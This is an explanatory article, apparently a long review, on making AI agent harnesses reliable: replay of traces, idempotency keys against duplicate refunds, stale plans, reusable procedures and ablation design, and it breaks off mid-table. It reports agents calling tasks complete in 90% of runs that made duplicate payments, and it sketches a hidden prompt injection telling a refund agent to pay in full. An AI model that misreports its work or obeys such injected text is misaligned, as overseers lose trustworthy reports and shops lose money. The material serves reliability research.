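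Khatchadourian recommends that a harness keep failed attempts separate from the retries that follow them, because a later success can otherwise hide an earlier failure. The harness should also store both the model's answer and the decision that the software extracted from it, which would have settled the doubt about the "quarantine" decisions. It should keep the tools' results themselves, because a hash can show that a result changed but not how.

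Other researchers also need access to these records. The public files for the July runs contain only summary results, so outsiders can check the averages but cannot see which inputs or results changed in a particular case.

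## When a recorded action or procedure can be run again

Besides showing what happened, a trace of the $64 refund can help engineers test a new prompt, resume interrupted work or handle later tickets. People call all of these replay, but they fall into four uses with different risks:

- Reconstructing the record: someone reads the trace to work out what the agent did. No model or tool runs.
- Running with stored responses: the model handles the ticket again, but each time it calls a tool, the harness returns the recorded result.
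- Running live again: the agent gets the same ticket with working tools.
- Reusing the run as a procedure: the engineers turn the recorded steps into a script or a set of instructions for later tickets.

Reading a trace cannot issue a payment, and neither can running the agent with stored responses, as long as the harness intercepts every tool call. But a new prompt may lead the agent to look up something the original run never requested, such as the customer's earlier refunds. The harness has no stored response for that request, and if it calls the real tool instead, the test becomes partly live.

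A live run and a reused procedure can both send money unless they use a copy of the database and a dummy payment service. Engineers who change one step of a run and replay it to find the cause of a failure must also choose between stored responses and live tools.

### A payment that times out

Suppose the agent asks the payment company to refund $64 and the request times out. The agent sees the same timeout whether the request never arrived, the refund went through but the reply was lost, or the company is still processing the refund.

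An AI system that doesn't know whether its payment request went through could send the request again without checking, which is a blind retry. It could look for the payment in the payment company's list and retry only if the payment is missing. Or it could use an idempotency key, a unique label attached to the first request and to every retry. A payment company that supports these keys carries out at most one request per key and answers any repeat with the original result.

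The customer should receive $64 in total:

| What happened to the first request | Blind retry | Check, then retry if missing | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | $64 | $64 | $64 |
| The payment went through, but the reply got lost | $128 | $64 | $64 |
| The payment goes through after the retry | $128 | $128 | $64 |

The check fails in the last row because the payment is not in the list yet. It would also fail in the second row if the list were out of date. The key works in every row because the payment company recognises the repeat, however late the first request goes through.

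Now suppose the shop corrects the invoice before the agent retries, and the right refund becomes $80. Under the rules of the payment company Stripe, a service rejects a key that returns with different details. The customer would receive:

| Second request | Total if the first payment went through | Total if the first request never arrived |
|---|---|---|
| $64 with the same key | $64 | $64 |
| $80 with the same key | $64, because the service rejects the request | $80 |
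| $80 with a new key | $144 | $80 |

The key prevents a duplicate payment, but the payment company compares requests only with one another, not with the invoice. If the first request never arrived, repeating it exactly pays the outdated amount. If the first payment went through, the agent has to find that out and send the missing $16 as a separate payment with a new key.

How a harness creates keys also matters. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) calculate the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a rounded time. This formula produces a new key when the amount changes, which leads to the $144 in the table. It could also block a legitimate refund, because two refunds with the same details in the same period would share a key.

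### How often agents repeat an action

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how agents deal with such failures. Li built LIMBO, a simulated workplace with six services, including billing, email and software deployment. An agent might be told to bill several customers and notify the finance team, doing everything exactly once. LIMBO makes one of the agent's requests fail in a chosen way and keeps a ledger of every action that took effect, so the grading does not depend on the agent's report.

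The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models, a minimal harness and three harnesses in real use. In the main experiment, only the billing service and one social network accepted keys. The table shows how often the agent's task ended with a duplicate action, for the eight models that completed the whole experiment:

| Model | A check can show what happened | Request still in progress | Request delivered twice |
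|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |

The first column combines lost replies, misleading server errors and half-finished batches. Strong models handled these well because they checked before retrying. The last column barely varies because the network delivers the request twice but the agent sees an ordinary success message, so it has no sign that anything went wrong. The percentages in that column mostly reflect how many of the tested actions lacked protection against repeats.

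Checking often misled the agent when a request was still in progress. In 297 runs, the agent repeated the request within a minute of the timeout, and 69% of these runs ended with a duplicate. In another 123 runs, the agent waited at least a minute before repeating it, and all of them ended with a duplicate. In nearly all of those 123 runs, the agent was allowing time for a slow list to update, but it counted from the timeout instead of from when the original request would finish, which it didn't know.

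The six strongest models caused duplicates in 13% of runs when tools offered no way to check, compared with 28% when they could consult an up-to-date list and 31% when the list lagged. Without a list, they usually asked a human operator. The simulated operator always knew the truth, so a real one might help less.

Li also proves that no method of checking can solve the problem unless someone knows how long a request can stay in progress. Suppose an agent has no key, always completes the payment within T minutes if the first request never arrived, and uses a list that lags by λ minutes. If the first request goes through after more than T + λ minutes, the agent will pay twice. It retries because everything it can observe up to that point is the same as if the first request had never arrived.

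If processing time has a known limit of Δ minutes, the agent can wait Δ + λ minutes and then check. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds before checking avoided duplicates and completed the task in 99% of runs, slightly better than agents with keys. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait succeeded in only 84% of runs, and runs took 50 minutes on average. Keys that the harness attached automatically succeeded in 94% of runs and took 1.5 minutes.

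To test the effect of keys directly, Li gave four of the models the same tasks and faults but let every action that was not already idempotent accept a key. The agents attached a key in 98% of runs without any help from the harness. Duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for requests still in progress and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice. None of the 432 late requests that agents retried with the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the first attempt had no key or the agent changed the key for the retry.

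Measuring task completion would have missed most of this. In the experiment that compared ways of recovering from faults, all four models completed essentially 100% of tasks if extra actions did not count against them, but their success rates fell to between 59% and 79% when extra actions did count. The agents' own reports were no better. In the main experiment, they described the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

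The choice of harness made little difference, although Li gave all the harnesses the same extra instructions and tools, which reduced the differences between them. But automatic retries inside the connection software repeated requests before the model received any error, and this cut the share of tasks completed without a duplicate from 72% to 50%.

Li also estimated how much of the variation in duplicates each factor explained. The model accounted for 53% of the explained variation for faults that a check could settle, while the tool's rules accounted for 81% for the other faults. Li added this split after registering the study's plan, so it is exploratory. In the planned analysis, which combined all the faults, the model accounted for only 9%.

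### Checking before a retry

Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper around the tools that checks whether an action has taken effect before it retries, and attaches a key to each request. They used one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and two tasks: activating a customer's account, which includes sending one welcome message, and recording an invoice. Each combination of task, method and fault level had 25 runs, 300 in total. These are the shares of runs with a duplicate action:

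| Fault level | Account, blind retry | Account, with wrapper | Invoice, blind retry | Invoice, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

Two of the six reductions narrowly miss the usual threshold of p < 0.05 (p = 0.050 and 0.062, both on the account task), although Mansoor and colleagues describe all six as significant. For the blind-retry condition, they prompted the model to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so the comparison measures the wrapper's effect on a bad policy, not how often the model would retry blindly without being told to.

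In the invoice task, the final result again reveals little about whether an action was repeated. At the high fault level, blind retries left the invoice correctly recorded in 96% of runs, even though 76% of runs included a repeated action.

In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs and caused duplicates in 20%. When the agent could retry after a failed check, the figures were 72% and 28%. Blind retries did worst, at 58% and 42%. Most of the benefit seems to come from checking, and a retry after a check still carries some risk.

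### Checking whether a step's inputs have changed

To detect that the invoice had changed, the harness needs a record of what each step read, because neither a key nor a list of payments would show the change. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to decide which steps of a workflow remain usable when a user changes the instructions halfway through.

For a step x, let R(x) be everything it read and Δ everything that has changed since it started. The step is valid only if R(x) and Δ have nothing in common and every earlier step it relied on is still current. The condition for reusing its result is

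reuse(x) ⇒ valid(x) ∧ effectSafe(x).

The second part, effectSafe(x), concerns the step's effects outside the workflow, such as payments. The system holds these back until the checks pass, and an effect it cannot undo needs special handling or stops the workflow. Unless the system can establish both parts of the condition, it reruns the step or blocks it.

Suppose a step adds up the prices on an order and gets $64. Changing the customer's phone number does not affect that total, but correcting a price does. So does adding an item, even if the prices the step read stay the same. The system therefore records that the step went through the whole list, as well as the individual prices. It also records values that only determined what happened next, such as the customer's account type if the agent read it to decide whether a manager had to approve the refund.

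The invoice could still change after the system decides to keep the $64, so the system checks again just before it publishes a result or releases a payment.

In 15,939 test runs, the output always matched that of a full restart with the latest information, and no outdated action took effect. One load test accounted for 15,000 of the runs, and 300 runs were designed to combine awkward conditions, such as late reads and several changes in a row. In two applications, the system used 41% to 56% fewer model calls than a full restart.

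If reusing recorded work gives the same result as a full restart, the reuse introduced no errors, but both results can still be wrong. The guarantee that they match also depends on the record of reads. In the 48 cases without detailed records, the system fell back to a full restart. Qi and colleagues tested the system within a single running process and do not claim that it survives crashes.

### A current memory and an outdated plan

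The problem is harder when one agent makes a plan and another carries it out. Suppose the first agent plans a $64 refund using version 3 of the invoice, and the shop then issues version 4. The second agent may have version 4 in its memory and still follow the plan.

Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026), in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, present PLANFENCE, which attaches the versions of its inputs to each plan. Let D(a) be the inputs that the application's developers have declared relevant to action a. For each input k, let F(k) be the version behind the plan and H(k) the current version according to whoever owns that input. The plan's inputs are current if

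F(k) = H(k) for every k in D(a).

In the example, F is version 3 and H is version 4, so the check fails. Comparing the second agent's memory with H would miss the problem, because both are at version 4. When PLANFENCE finds a mismatch, it allows one new plan, checks again, and blocks the action if the inputs still don't match.

Chen and colleagues tested PLANFENCE in 30 runs with five agents each, changing one requirement after the planning stage. With PLANFENCE, the agent never acted on the outdated plan, and all 30 tasks succeeded. With a method that only refreshed the agent's memory, the agent acted on the outdated plan in all 30 runs, but this method could not have succeeded because it refreshed the memory only after the agent had chosen its action. Another version refreshed the memory earlier, and the agent adapted its action in 28 of 30 runs. Every task still failed because a later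 agent had outdated information and undid the correct action.

In a second experiment, an existing checking program detected none of 30 changes when given only what the second agent had read. It detected all 30 when given the versions behind the inherited plan. The program could already compare versions and lacked only the record of what the first agent had used.

PLANFENCE cannot detect a change in an undeclared input. It also leaves a short gap between the check and the action, and in one live run an input changed during that gap. A decision can be wrong even when its inputs are current, as two of 30 recorded decisions were in a control test where nothing changed. The check also does not replace an idempotency key, because the same $64 payment would pass twice if the invoice had not changed.

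### Genuine results in the wrong context

When a harness resumes an interrupted run, it may combine stored tool results with live tools. The agent can then take a wrong action even if every result is genuine. For example, it might receive the identity check from another customer's ticket, or an approval that a manager has since withdrawn.

*TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in three agent frameworks with such results. When a result belonged to a different task, the agents left the simulated system in a wrong final state in about 65% of runs on average. Model averages ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 5 to 97% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but averages differed little between frameworks.

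They also tested results that were out of date, already used, or in the wrong order. Most combinations of model and framework failed every time. One model, Qwen3.8-Max, had rejected every result from another task in the same file-sharing scenario but failed all of these tests. Recognising a result about the wrong object therefore doesn't show that a model will notice an outdated one. They compared models on these three problems only in that scenario, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

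Checks in the harness removed the errors without blocking legitimate actions. One matched each result to its pending call, another allowed each result to support only one action, and a third rejected actions based on an outdated state. Zhi and colleagues tested these checks with one model in one framework, so the results show that the approach can work but not how reliable it is in general.

### Turning a successful run into a fixed procedure

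If agents keep solving the same kind of task, a company could save one successful method as a script. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, call this forming a habit. Both work for the company Pheo, so they are evaluating their own proposal.

They first gave four models 42 questions about a database to answer by writing a query, and asked each question three times. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote exactly the same query all three times for 26 questions, and the other models did so for 11 to 13. This measure exaggerates the inconsistency, because two differently written queries can fetch the same data. The models' answers were correct all three times on 76% to 86% of the questions.

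The replacement is a set of query templates with blanks for values such as a customer's name. A guard checks whether a template fits the request, and any request it rejects goes to an ordinary agent. In a test of 456 requests that the guard accepted, the system chose the same template and values on all five attempts at each request (2,280 calls in total). This result is strong evidence of repeatability but does not show that the choices were correct.

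The first guard recognised only phrases from its examples, so it declined all 40 questions when Weber and Taneja reworded them. This was safe but saved no work. They replaced it with a small language model that chose the template and filled in the values. The new guard accepted 39 of the 40 rewordings and got one wrong, or 2.6% of those it accepted. With so few requests, the 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 13.2%.

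A question about "product-category support tickets" called for the category "product", but the guard filled in "product-category". The error was easy to miss because the query ran normally and returned 0 instead of the right answer, 19.

The researchers then wrote 80 requests close to the limits of what the templates could handle. The guard accepted 50 and got 13 of those wrong, or 26%. In nine of the 13 errors, it chose the right template but filled in the wrong value. It declined about 91% of the requests that no template fitted. Because the requests were difficult by design, 26% is not an estimate of the error rate in ordinary use.

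Weber and Taneja also propose a trace check that compares a new procedure's steps with those of the agent it replaces. The check could not have detected 11 of the 13 errors at any threshold, because it records which tool a procedure called and what kinds of input it supplied, but not the input values. A query for the wrong category therefore leaves the same trace as a query for the right one.

A refund procedure that misreads an order number could fail in the same way, calling the right tools in the right order but paying the wrong customer. It would repeat the mistake each time it received that request. Weber and Taneja suggest adding simple checks on the values themselves. For a refund, the harness could confirm that the order belongs to the customer who sent the ticket.

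### Procedures that can fall back on the model

A script can also fail because the website or software it uses has changed. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) stores each procedure as a notebook with code and written instructions for its steps. The system checks whether conditions are as expected before and after a step. If the code no longer works, the model follows the written instructions for that step, and if those fail too, it works from a short statement of the step's purpose.

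The system succeeded on 53.7% of 812 website tasks at the first attempt, compared with 49.8% for the best alternative. The researchers then ran the successful tasks three more times without updating the procedures, but changed details such as the wording of the request. The procedures worked in all three runs for 91.7% of these tasks. The figure was 76.2% for ReasoningBank and 71.6% for AWM, two systems that store past experience as text for the model. Each system was rerun only on the tasks it had first completed, so the three percentages cover different sets of tasks.

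Weber and Taneja measured whether a procedure made the same choices when it received exactly the same request again. El Hattami and colleagues measured whether a procedure still succeeded under somewhat different conditions, which is closer to what a company needs to know before reusing it. About one in twelve procedures that had worked once failed at least once in the next three runs.

A test with the programming platform GitLab involved larger changes. Each system learned procedures on version 15 and then attempted 180 tasks on version 18, either with those procedures or from a fresh start:

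| System | Tasks completed from a fresh start | Tasks completed with the old procedures |
|---|---|---|
| SKILL.nb | 110 | 111 |
| ReasoningBank | 90 | 70 |
| AWM | 88 | 62 |

The old procedures neither harmed SKILL.nb nor noticeably raised its success rate. The other two systems did worse starting with outdated experience than with none. El Hattami and colleagues attribute the difference to the checks and fallbacks. A separate test on harder tasks supports this explanation. The success rate fell from 38.4% to 32.6% without the checks, and to 31.0% when the procedures contained only code.

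Repairing a procedure for one task can break it for another. After a limited number of repairs, SKILL.nb had recovered 72.9% of the failed tasks, and the repairs had caused new failures in 4.2% of cases. The other two systems recovered fewer tasks and had new failures in 15% and 17% of cases.

The checks catch only the errors they test for. If the check after a payment tests only for a confirmation page, a payment of the wrong amount will pass. In a related test of repeated use, the researchers also reset the websites between rounds. This made the comparison fair, but it also meant that the effects of an action in one round could not cause problems in the next.

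### Conditions that a past success leaves untested

Anyone who only reads the trace can ignore these problems. But before the shop reuses the $64 run to pay someone, it has to consider facts that the original success could not test:

| Condition | How reuse could go wrong | What to check before paying |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | The invoice or the refund policy has changed | Whether the versions behind the decision are still current |
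| Authority | A manager approved only the original payment | Whether someone with authority has approved this payment under the present rules |
| Order | The payment starts before this customer's identity check finishes | Whether each required step has finished for this ticket |
| Repeated effects | An earlier request has already paid the customer | Whether a payment exists or is in progress, with one key for each intended payment |
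| Coverage of the new request | The customer returned only part of the order, but the procedure assumes a full return | Whether the procedure handles this kind of request, and whether it has read the values correctly |

The harness should enforce these checks wherever it can, because telling the model about a problem may not be enough. In one test by Zhi and colleagues, GPT-5.5 received an old result that had once justified sharing a file. Explicitly marking the earlier permission as withdrawn reduced the share of runs in which the agent acted without permission from 100% to 20%.

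## Testing whether one component caused an effect

A harness can have a dozen parts, such as search tools, a memory and checks before each payment, and a company that maintains them will want to know which ones help. Suppose the shop gives its refund agent two ways to learn the refund policy. Component A is the policy-search tool, and component B is a summary of the rules in the prompt. The engineers run the same 100 tickets with each combination and count the correct refunds:

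| | Without the summary (B) | With the summary (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the search tool (A) | 40 | 60 |
| With the search tool (A) | 60 | 62 |

Leaving chance variation aside, the engineers could describe the tool's effect in four ways:

- Adding the tool to the bare agent gains 60 − 40 = 20 correct refunds.
- Removing the tool from the full agent loses 62 − 60 = 2.
- The interaction is 62 − 60 − 60 + 40 = −18. This is the tool's effect with the summary (2) minus its effect without the summary (20).
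- The Shapley value is the tool's average gain over both orders in which the engineers could add the two components, (20 + 2) / 2 = 11.

The summary has the same four values. No single value is the tool's contribution, because the tool's effect depends on whether the agent already has the summary. The relevant number is 2 if the shop has both and wants to save money, and 20 if it has neither and can afford only one. The interaction is negative because either component alone gives the agent most of the information it needs.

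The two Shapley values add up to 22, the whole gain from 40 to 62, so they are useful for dividing credit, for example between the two teams that built the components. But no single change to this agent raises or lowers its score by 11.

With n components, the Shapley value of A is

φ_A = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and A) − v(S)],

where v is the score with a given set of components, and S runs over every set that leaves out A. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the components in S come before A.

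Components can also depend on each other. If the agent scored 40 with neither component, 40 with either one alone, and 62 with both, perhaps because it never uses the tool unless the summary mentions it, removing either component would lose 22 points. The two losses would add up to 44, twice the actual gain. In the original example, the two losses add up to only 4. Adding up the losses from separate removals can therefore overstate or understate the components' combined effect.

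### Backup heads in a language model

Redundancy also occurs inside models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which first mapped GPT-2 Small's circuit for the sentences about John and Mary, describes backup attention heads that take over copying the name when researchers disable the heads that normally do most of it.

Suppose one head usually does the copying and one backup can replace it. The model's margin for the right name might look like this:

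| Heads that can work | Margin for the right name |
|---|---|
| Both | 4.0 |
| Usual head only | 4.0 |
| Backup head only | 3.5 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

Disabling the usual head lowers the margin by only 0.5, although this head does all the copying in an ordinary run. The Shapley values are 2.0 for the usual head and 1.5 for the backup, so the backup gets credit for work it does only when the usual head is disabled.

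A researcher can measure the usual head's direct effect in an ordinary run by disabling it and using activation patching to hold the backup at its ordinary level of activity. The backup then can't take over, and the margin falls by 3.5. Someone who wants to stop the model from copying names would also need to know about the backup, because disabling the usual head alone would barely change the output.

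### One-at-a-time removal and factorial designs

With four components, an engineer has three common ways to plan the experiment:

| Design | Combinations to run | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time removal | 5 | The loss from removing each component from the full system |
| Full factorial | 16 | Every component's average effect and every interaction |
| Half fraction | 8 | Average effects, if interactions among three components are negligible |

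Removing one component at a time takes few resources and is the right test for deciding whether to drop one part, but it can't detect interactions between components. Woo, Lee and Huang (2026), in *YouRA*, removed each of four components from an agent that plans experiments, runs them and writes papers. Each removal significantly lowered the quality score, and they conclude that the results support "separable contributions".

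The losses show that the full system did worse without each component. But in the invented case where neither component helps alone, removing either one also causes a loss. Showing that the components contribute separately would require testing the system with several of them missing at once. Woo and colleagues point out that differences between the losses don't support a reliable ranking of the components.

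A full factorial design tests every combination, but the number doubles with each added component, reaching 1,024 for ten. A fractional factorial design tests a chosen part of them. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used a half fraction to study a coding agent that writes input files for GEOS, a program that simulates underground processes such as the storage of carbon dioxide. They tested four additions to the agent:

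- R lets the agent search the GEOS documentation by meaning.
- S checks the files when the agent tries to finish, and sends it back to work if they are missing or invalid.
- X gives the agent the same validity check as a tool to use while it works.
- M is a cheat sheet of GEOS terms in the prompt.

The score compares the agent's files with a reference solution on a scale from 0 to 1. On 17 tasks, with three runs of each combination, the averages were:

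| Components | Average score | Components | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | X and M | 0.921 |
| R and M | 0.885 | R and X | 0.893 |
| S and M | 0.919 | S and X | 0.917 |
| R and S | 0.857 | R, S, X and M | 0.885 |

The main effect of R is the average of the four scores with it minus the average of the four without it: 0.880 − 0.917 = −0.037. The other main effects are +0.011 for X, +0.008 for M and −0.008 for S. Judging by the reported variation between runs, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.009, so only the effect of R is clearly different from zero. The search tool lowered the score on average on these tasks.

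Testing only the fraction saves eight combinations, but it cannot separate some interactions from each other. Every tested combination has an even number of components, so the four combinations in which R and S are both present or both absent are also the four in which X and M are both present or both absent. Calculating the interaction of R and S from these scores, as we did for the refund agent, gives about −0.02. The calculation for X and M uses the same scores in the same groups, so it gives the same result.

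The experiment measures the sum of the R-S and X-M interactions. R and S might interfere with each other while X and M don't, or the reverse, or two larger interactions might partly cancel out. The standard error is about 0.018, so the true sum may also be zero. The R-X interaction is likewise confounded with S-M, and R-M with S-X. Each main effect is confounded with the interaction of the other three components, which researchers usually assume is small.

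The gain was larger on ten harder tasks. The score rose from 0.720 with no additions to 0.768 with X and M, 0.781 with S and X, and 0.783 with all three. Ho and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to avoiding a few disastrous results, such as unreadable files that scored 0. But every improved version contains X and at least one other addition, so these scores don't show whether X alone would be enough. Since S and X run the same check, they may be partly redundant, like the search tool and the summary.

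Choosing which outcome to measure matters as much as choosing which combinations to test. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviews 164 scholarly works and many practitioner reports and finds that improving one part of a system often does not improve the final result. For example, a new search tool could find the right policy page more often without increasing the number of correct refunds.

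### Keeping budget and information equal

Adding a component to an agent often changes other things too. The policy-search tool adds text to the prompt and may lead the agent to make more model calls. If the agent then does better, the improvement might come from the extra calls rather than the policy pages.

To check this, the engineers could let the agent without the tool make the same number of extra calls to review its work. They could also test a version with a dummy tool that returns equally long pages about unrelated policies. If the real tool beats the dummy, its advantage depends on what the pages contain. But irrelevant text may distract the agent and make the real tool look better than it is. Comparing the dummy version to the plain version, which has no tool, shows whether the dummy lowers the score.

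Two versions that make the same number of model calls may use different amounts of text, time and money. A comparison cannot equalise all of these, so the engineers have to choose which to equalise, based on what the shop cares about, and report the others.

The versions should also have equal access to the answers. An early GEOS cheat sheet contained file names from 13 of the 17 tasks used to compare components. Ho and colleagues then added an automatic scan that rejects cheat sheets with such names. Without the scan, a gain from the cheat sheet could have come from knowing which files to look for.

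Companies often change several things at once. In *Co-Sight Harness*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the language model fixed but changed both how a long business workflow was controlled and how the model received background knowledge. On 120 cases, the share completed without human help rose from 50% to 100%. A better model can't explain the gain, and neither can longer runs, since the time per case fell from 440 to 159 minutes.

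But the new system could also redo a rejected stage several times, so extra attempts may account for part of the improvement. The before-and-after figures are evidence about the whole package. Separating the effects of control and knowledge requires an ablation like the one Wang and colleagues ran separately. The simulated bank had a similar problem, because adding a judge also added other restrictions.

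### One model on two harnesses

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. When the benchmark launched, a model that completed a level in twice as many actions as the human reference scored 25% on that level, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

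ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness provides the same simple interface to every company's models, and the model selects which notes to carry forward from one action to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, OpenAI's term for condensing long conversations.

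The best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the full results allow a closer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
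| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Each row compares the same model at the same effort setting, so the change of harness is the obvious explanation for the difference in scores. Chance could account for some of the difference, since ARC Prize gives one score per setting and no error bars, but it is very unlikely to produce gaps this large. More spending doesn't explain the gaps either, because the Provider Adapter runs cost less at every setting ($17,332 compared with $26,098 at maximum effort).

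The harness and the reasoning effort also interact. Raising reasoning effort from none to the maximum adds 27.5 points with the Standard harness but only 1.9 with the Provider Adapter, partly because a model that already scores 96.7% has little room to improve. The 37-point gain from the harness therefore depends on the reasoning effort and, like the 20 refunds added by the search tool, is not a fixed property of the component.

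The comparison also doesn't show which feature of the Provider Adapter caused the difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar July test of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI describes benefits from each setting but gives no score for either alone. It also changed the conversation length limit from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens, although it says the two are nearly equivalent for these games. Two more runs, each with only one setting on, would have completed a factorial design.

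These scores also cannot show how much of Astra's 99.9% is due to the model and how much is due to the harness. Many people compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes, but Sol got that score with the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, 54.9 points higher than Sol.

If we count the model change first, the new model added 54.9 points and the Provider Adapter added another 37.2. The order affects these amounts, as it did for the search tool and the summary. To calculate the effects in the other order, we would need Sol's score with the Provider Adapter on the same games. We can't use OpenAI's figure of 38.3% for this because it comes from the public games and OpenAI's own version of the harness, but it does suggest that these features alone don't produce a near-perfect score.

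A harness can also help on one task and not on another. In a test described by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A harness built for a particular game may contain knowledge of how to play it, in which case runs with and without the harness don't have the same information. Li's study of duplicate actions found that the model mattered most for some faults and the tool's rules for others.

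François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out such harnesses but accepts general settings that any customer can use. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he acknowledges that using different settings for different companies may make comparisons less equal, and asks for clear reports of settings and costs. The Standard harness is better for comparing models through one interface, while the Provider Adapter comes closer to showing what a customer can achieve with Astra and OpenAI's features.

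### Replaying one failure from a chosen step

These results are all averages over many tasks, but an engineer investigating one wrong refund needs to know which step of that run caused it. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) proposes to find out by returning to a step, changing it and running the agent forward several times.

Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and pay a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the payment tool and writes a polite confirmation. The method works as follows:

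1. The engineer chooses a step and restores exactly what the agent had in front of it then, including the prompt, the tool descriptions and all earlier messages.
2. She changes that step. The basic change is to have the same model choose again from the same information. She can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier messages or switch to another model.
3. She lets the agent continue from there and make all later decisions afresh.
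4. She repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original run.
5. She does the same for the other steps.

With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Step that the model chooses again | Wrong refunds in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 30 |
| Decide to pay | 30 |
| Call the payment tool | 100 |
| Write the confirmation | 100 |

Restarting from the order lookup also makes the agent decide about the payment again, and that new decision rescues the run. This is why the lookup seems to matter as much as the decision to pay. To tell them apart, Shah looks for the point of commitment, the latest step at which choosing again still has an effect distinguishable from zero. In this example, that step is the decision to pay, and the call to the payment tool only carries it out.

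This rule's result depends on the number of reruns. If choosing again at a late step would rescue 10% of runs, ten reruns would all fail about 35% of the time, and the engineer could miss that step. With thousands of reruns, she might detect a 1% rescue rate at the payment call and name it as the point of commitment, although the earlier decision matters far more. She should look at the size of each effect as well as the rule's result.

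Choosing again also reveals only decisions that could have gone differently by chance. If the model obeyed the hidden instruction every time, every rerun would fail, whichever step she chose. She would find no point of commitment, even though the instruction caused the wrong refund. Deleting the instruction from the message and rerunning the agent would reveal the instruction's effect.

Shah tested the method on artificial processes with known causes. In one, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the method identified that step. In another, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. Reporting only the point of commitment would be misleading here, because that is the later of the two steps and both were necessary.

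Shah's figures imply that each of these steps goes wrong 30% of the time when the model chooses again. Choosing both again leaves a 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% chance of a bad outcome, so keeping both original choices raises that chance by 91 percentage points. Restarting at the earlier step lowers the chance by 91 points and restarting at the later one lowers it by 70, for a total of 161. Shapley values avoid this double counting. The exact value for each step is

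½ [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455.

Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant one, so the method works when its assumptions hold. The results do not show how well it works on real failures, because the validation used artificial processes and the demonstrations used dummy tools. Shah excludes tools with real side effects, such as payments.

### When a rerun succeeds by chance

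If an engineer changes a step and the next run succeeds, the change may not have caused the success. A task that succeeds in 10% of unchanged reruns will succeed at least once in three attempts 27% of the time. The engineer therefore has to compare reruns with and without the change.

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons for multi-agent systems. They ran 200 web tasks on three systems, all using DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature 0, and collected 536 failures. Their software, SymTrace, restarts a system and supplies the recorded model outputs and tool results up to a chosen step. It checks that each new request matches the recorded one and stops if it doesn't. The models and tools run live from the chosen step onwards.

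They first tried to reproduce each failure without repairing anything. A language model judged whether the same failure had occurred:

| Result | Complete rerun from the start | Replay up to the failed step, then live |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure in a single run | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Same failure in all three runs | 41.4% | 52.4% |

Nearly a third of the complete reruns either succeeded or failed in a different way from the original run. Replay's advantage in single runs grew from 9.8 points when it reused two or three recorded steps to 25.7 points when it reused at least nine. Even with an identical start, the later steps varied. In one case, Wikipedia's server had answered the original request but rejected the new one for exceeding its limit.

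Successful runs were unstable too. Luan and colleagues reran 54 of them three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. The result of a single rerun is therefore weak evidence about whether a repair worked.

They then compared six ways of repairing the 536 failures:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
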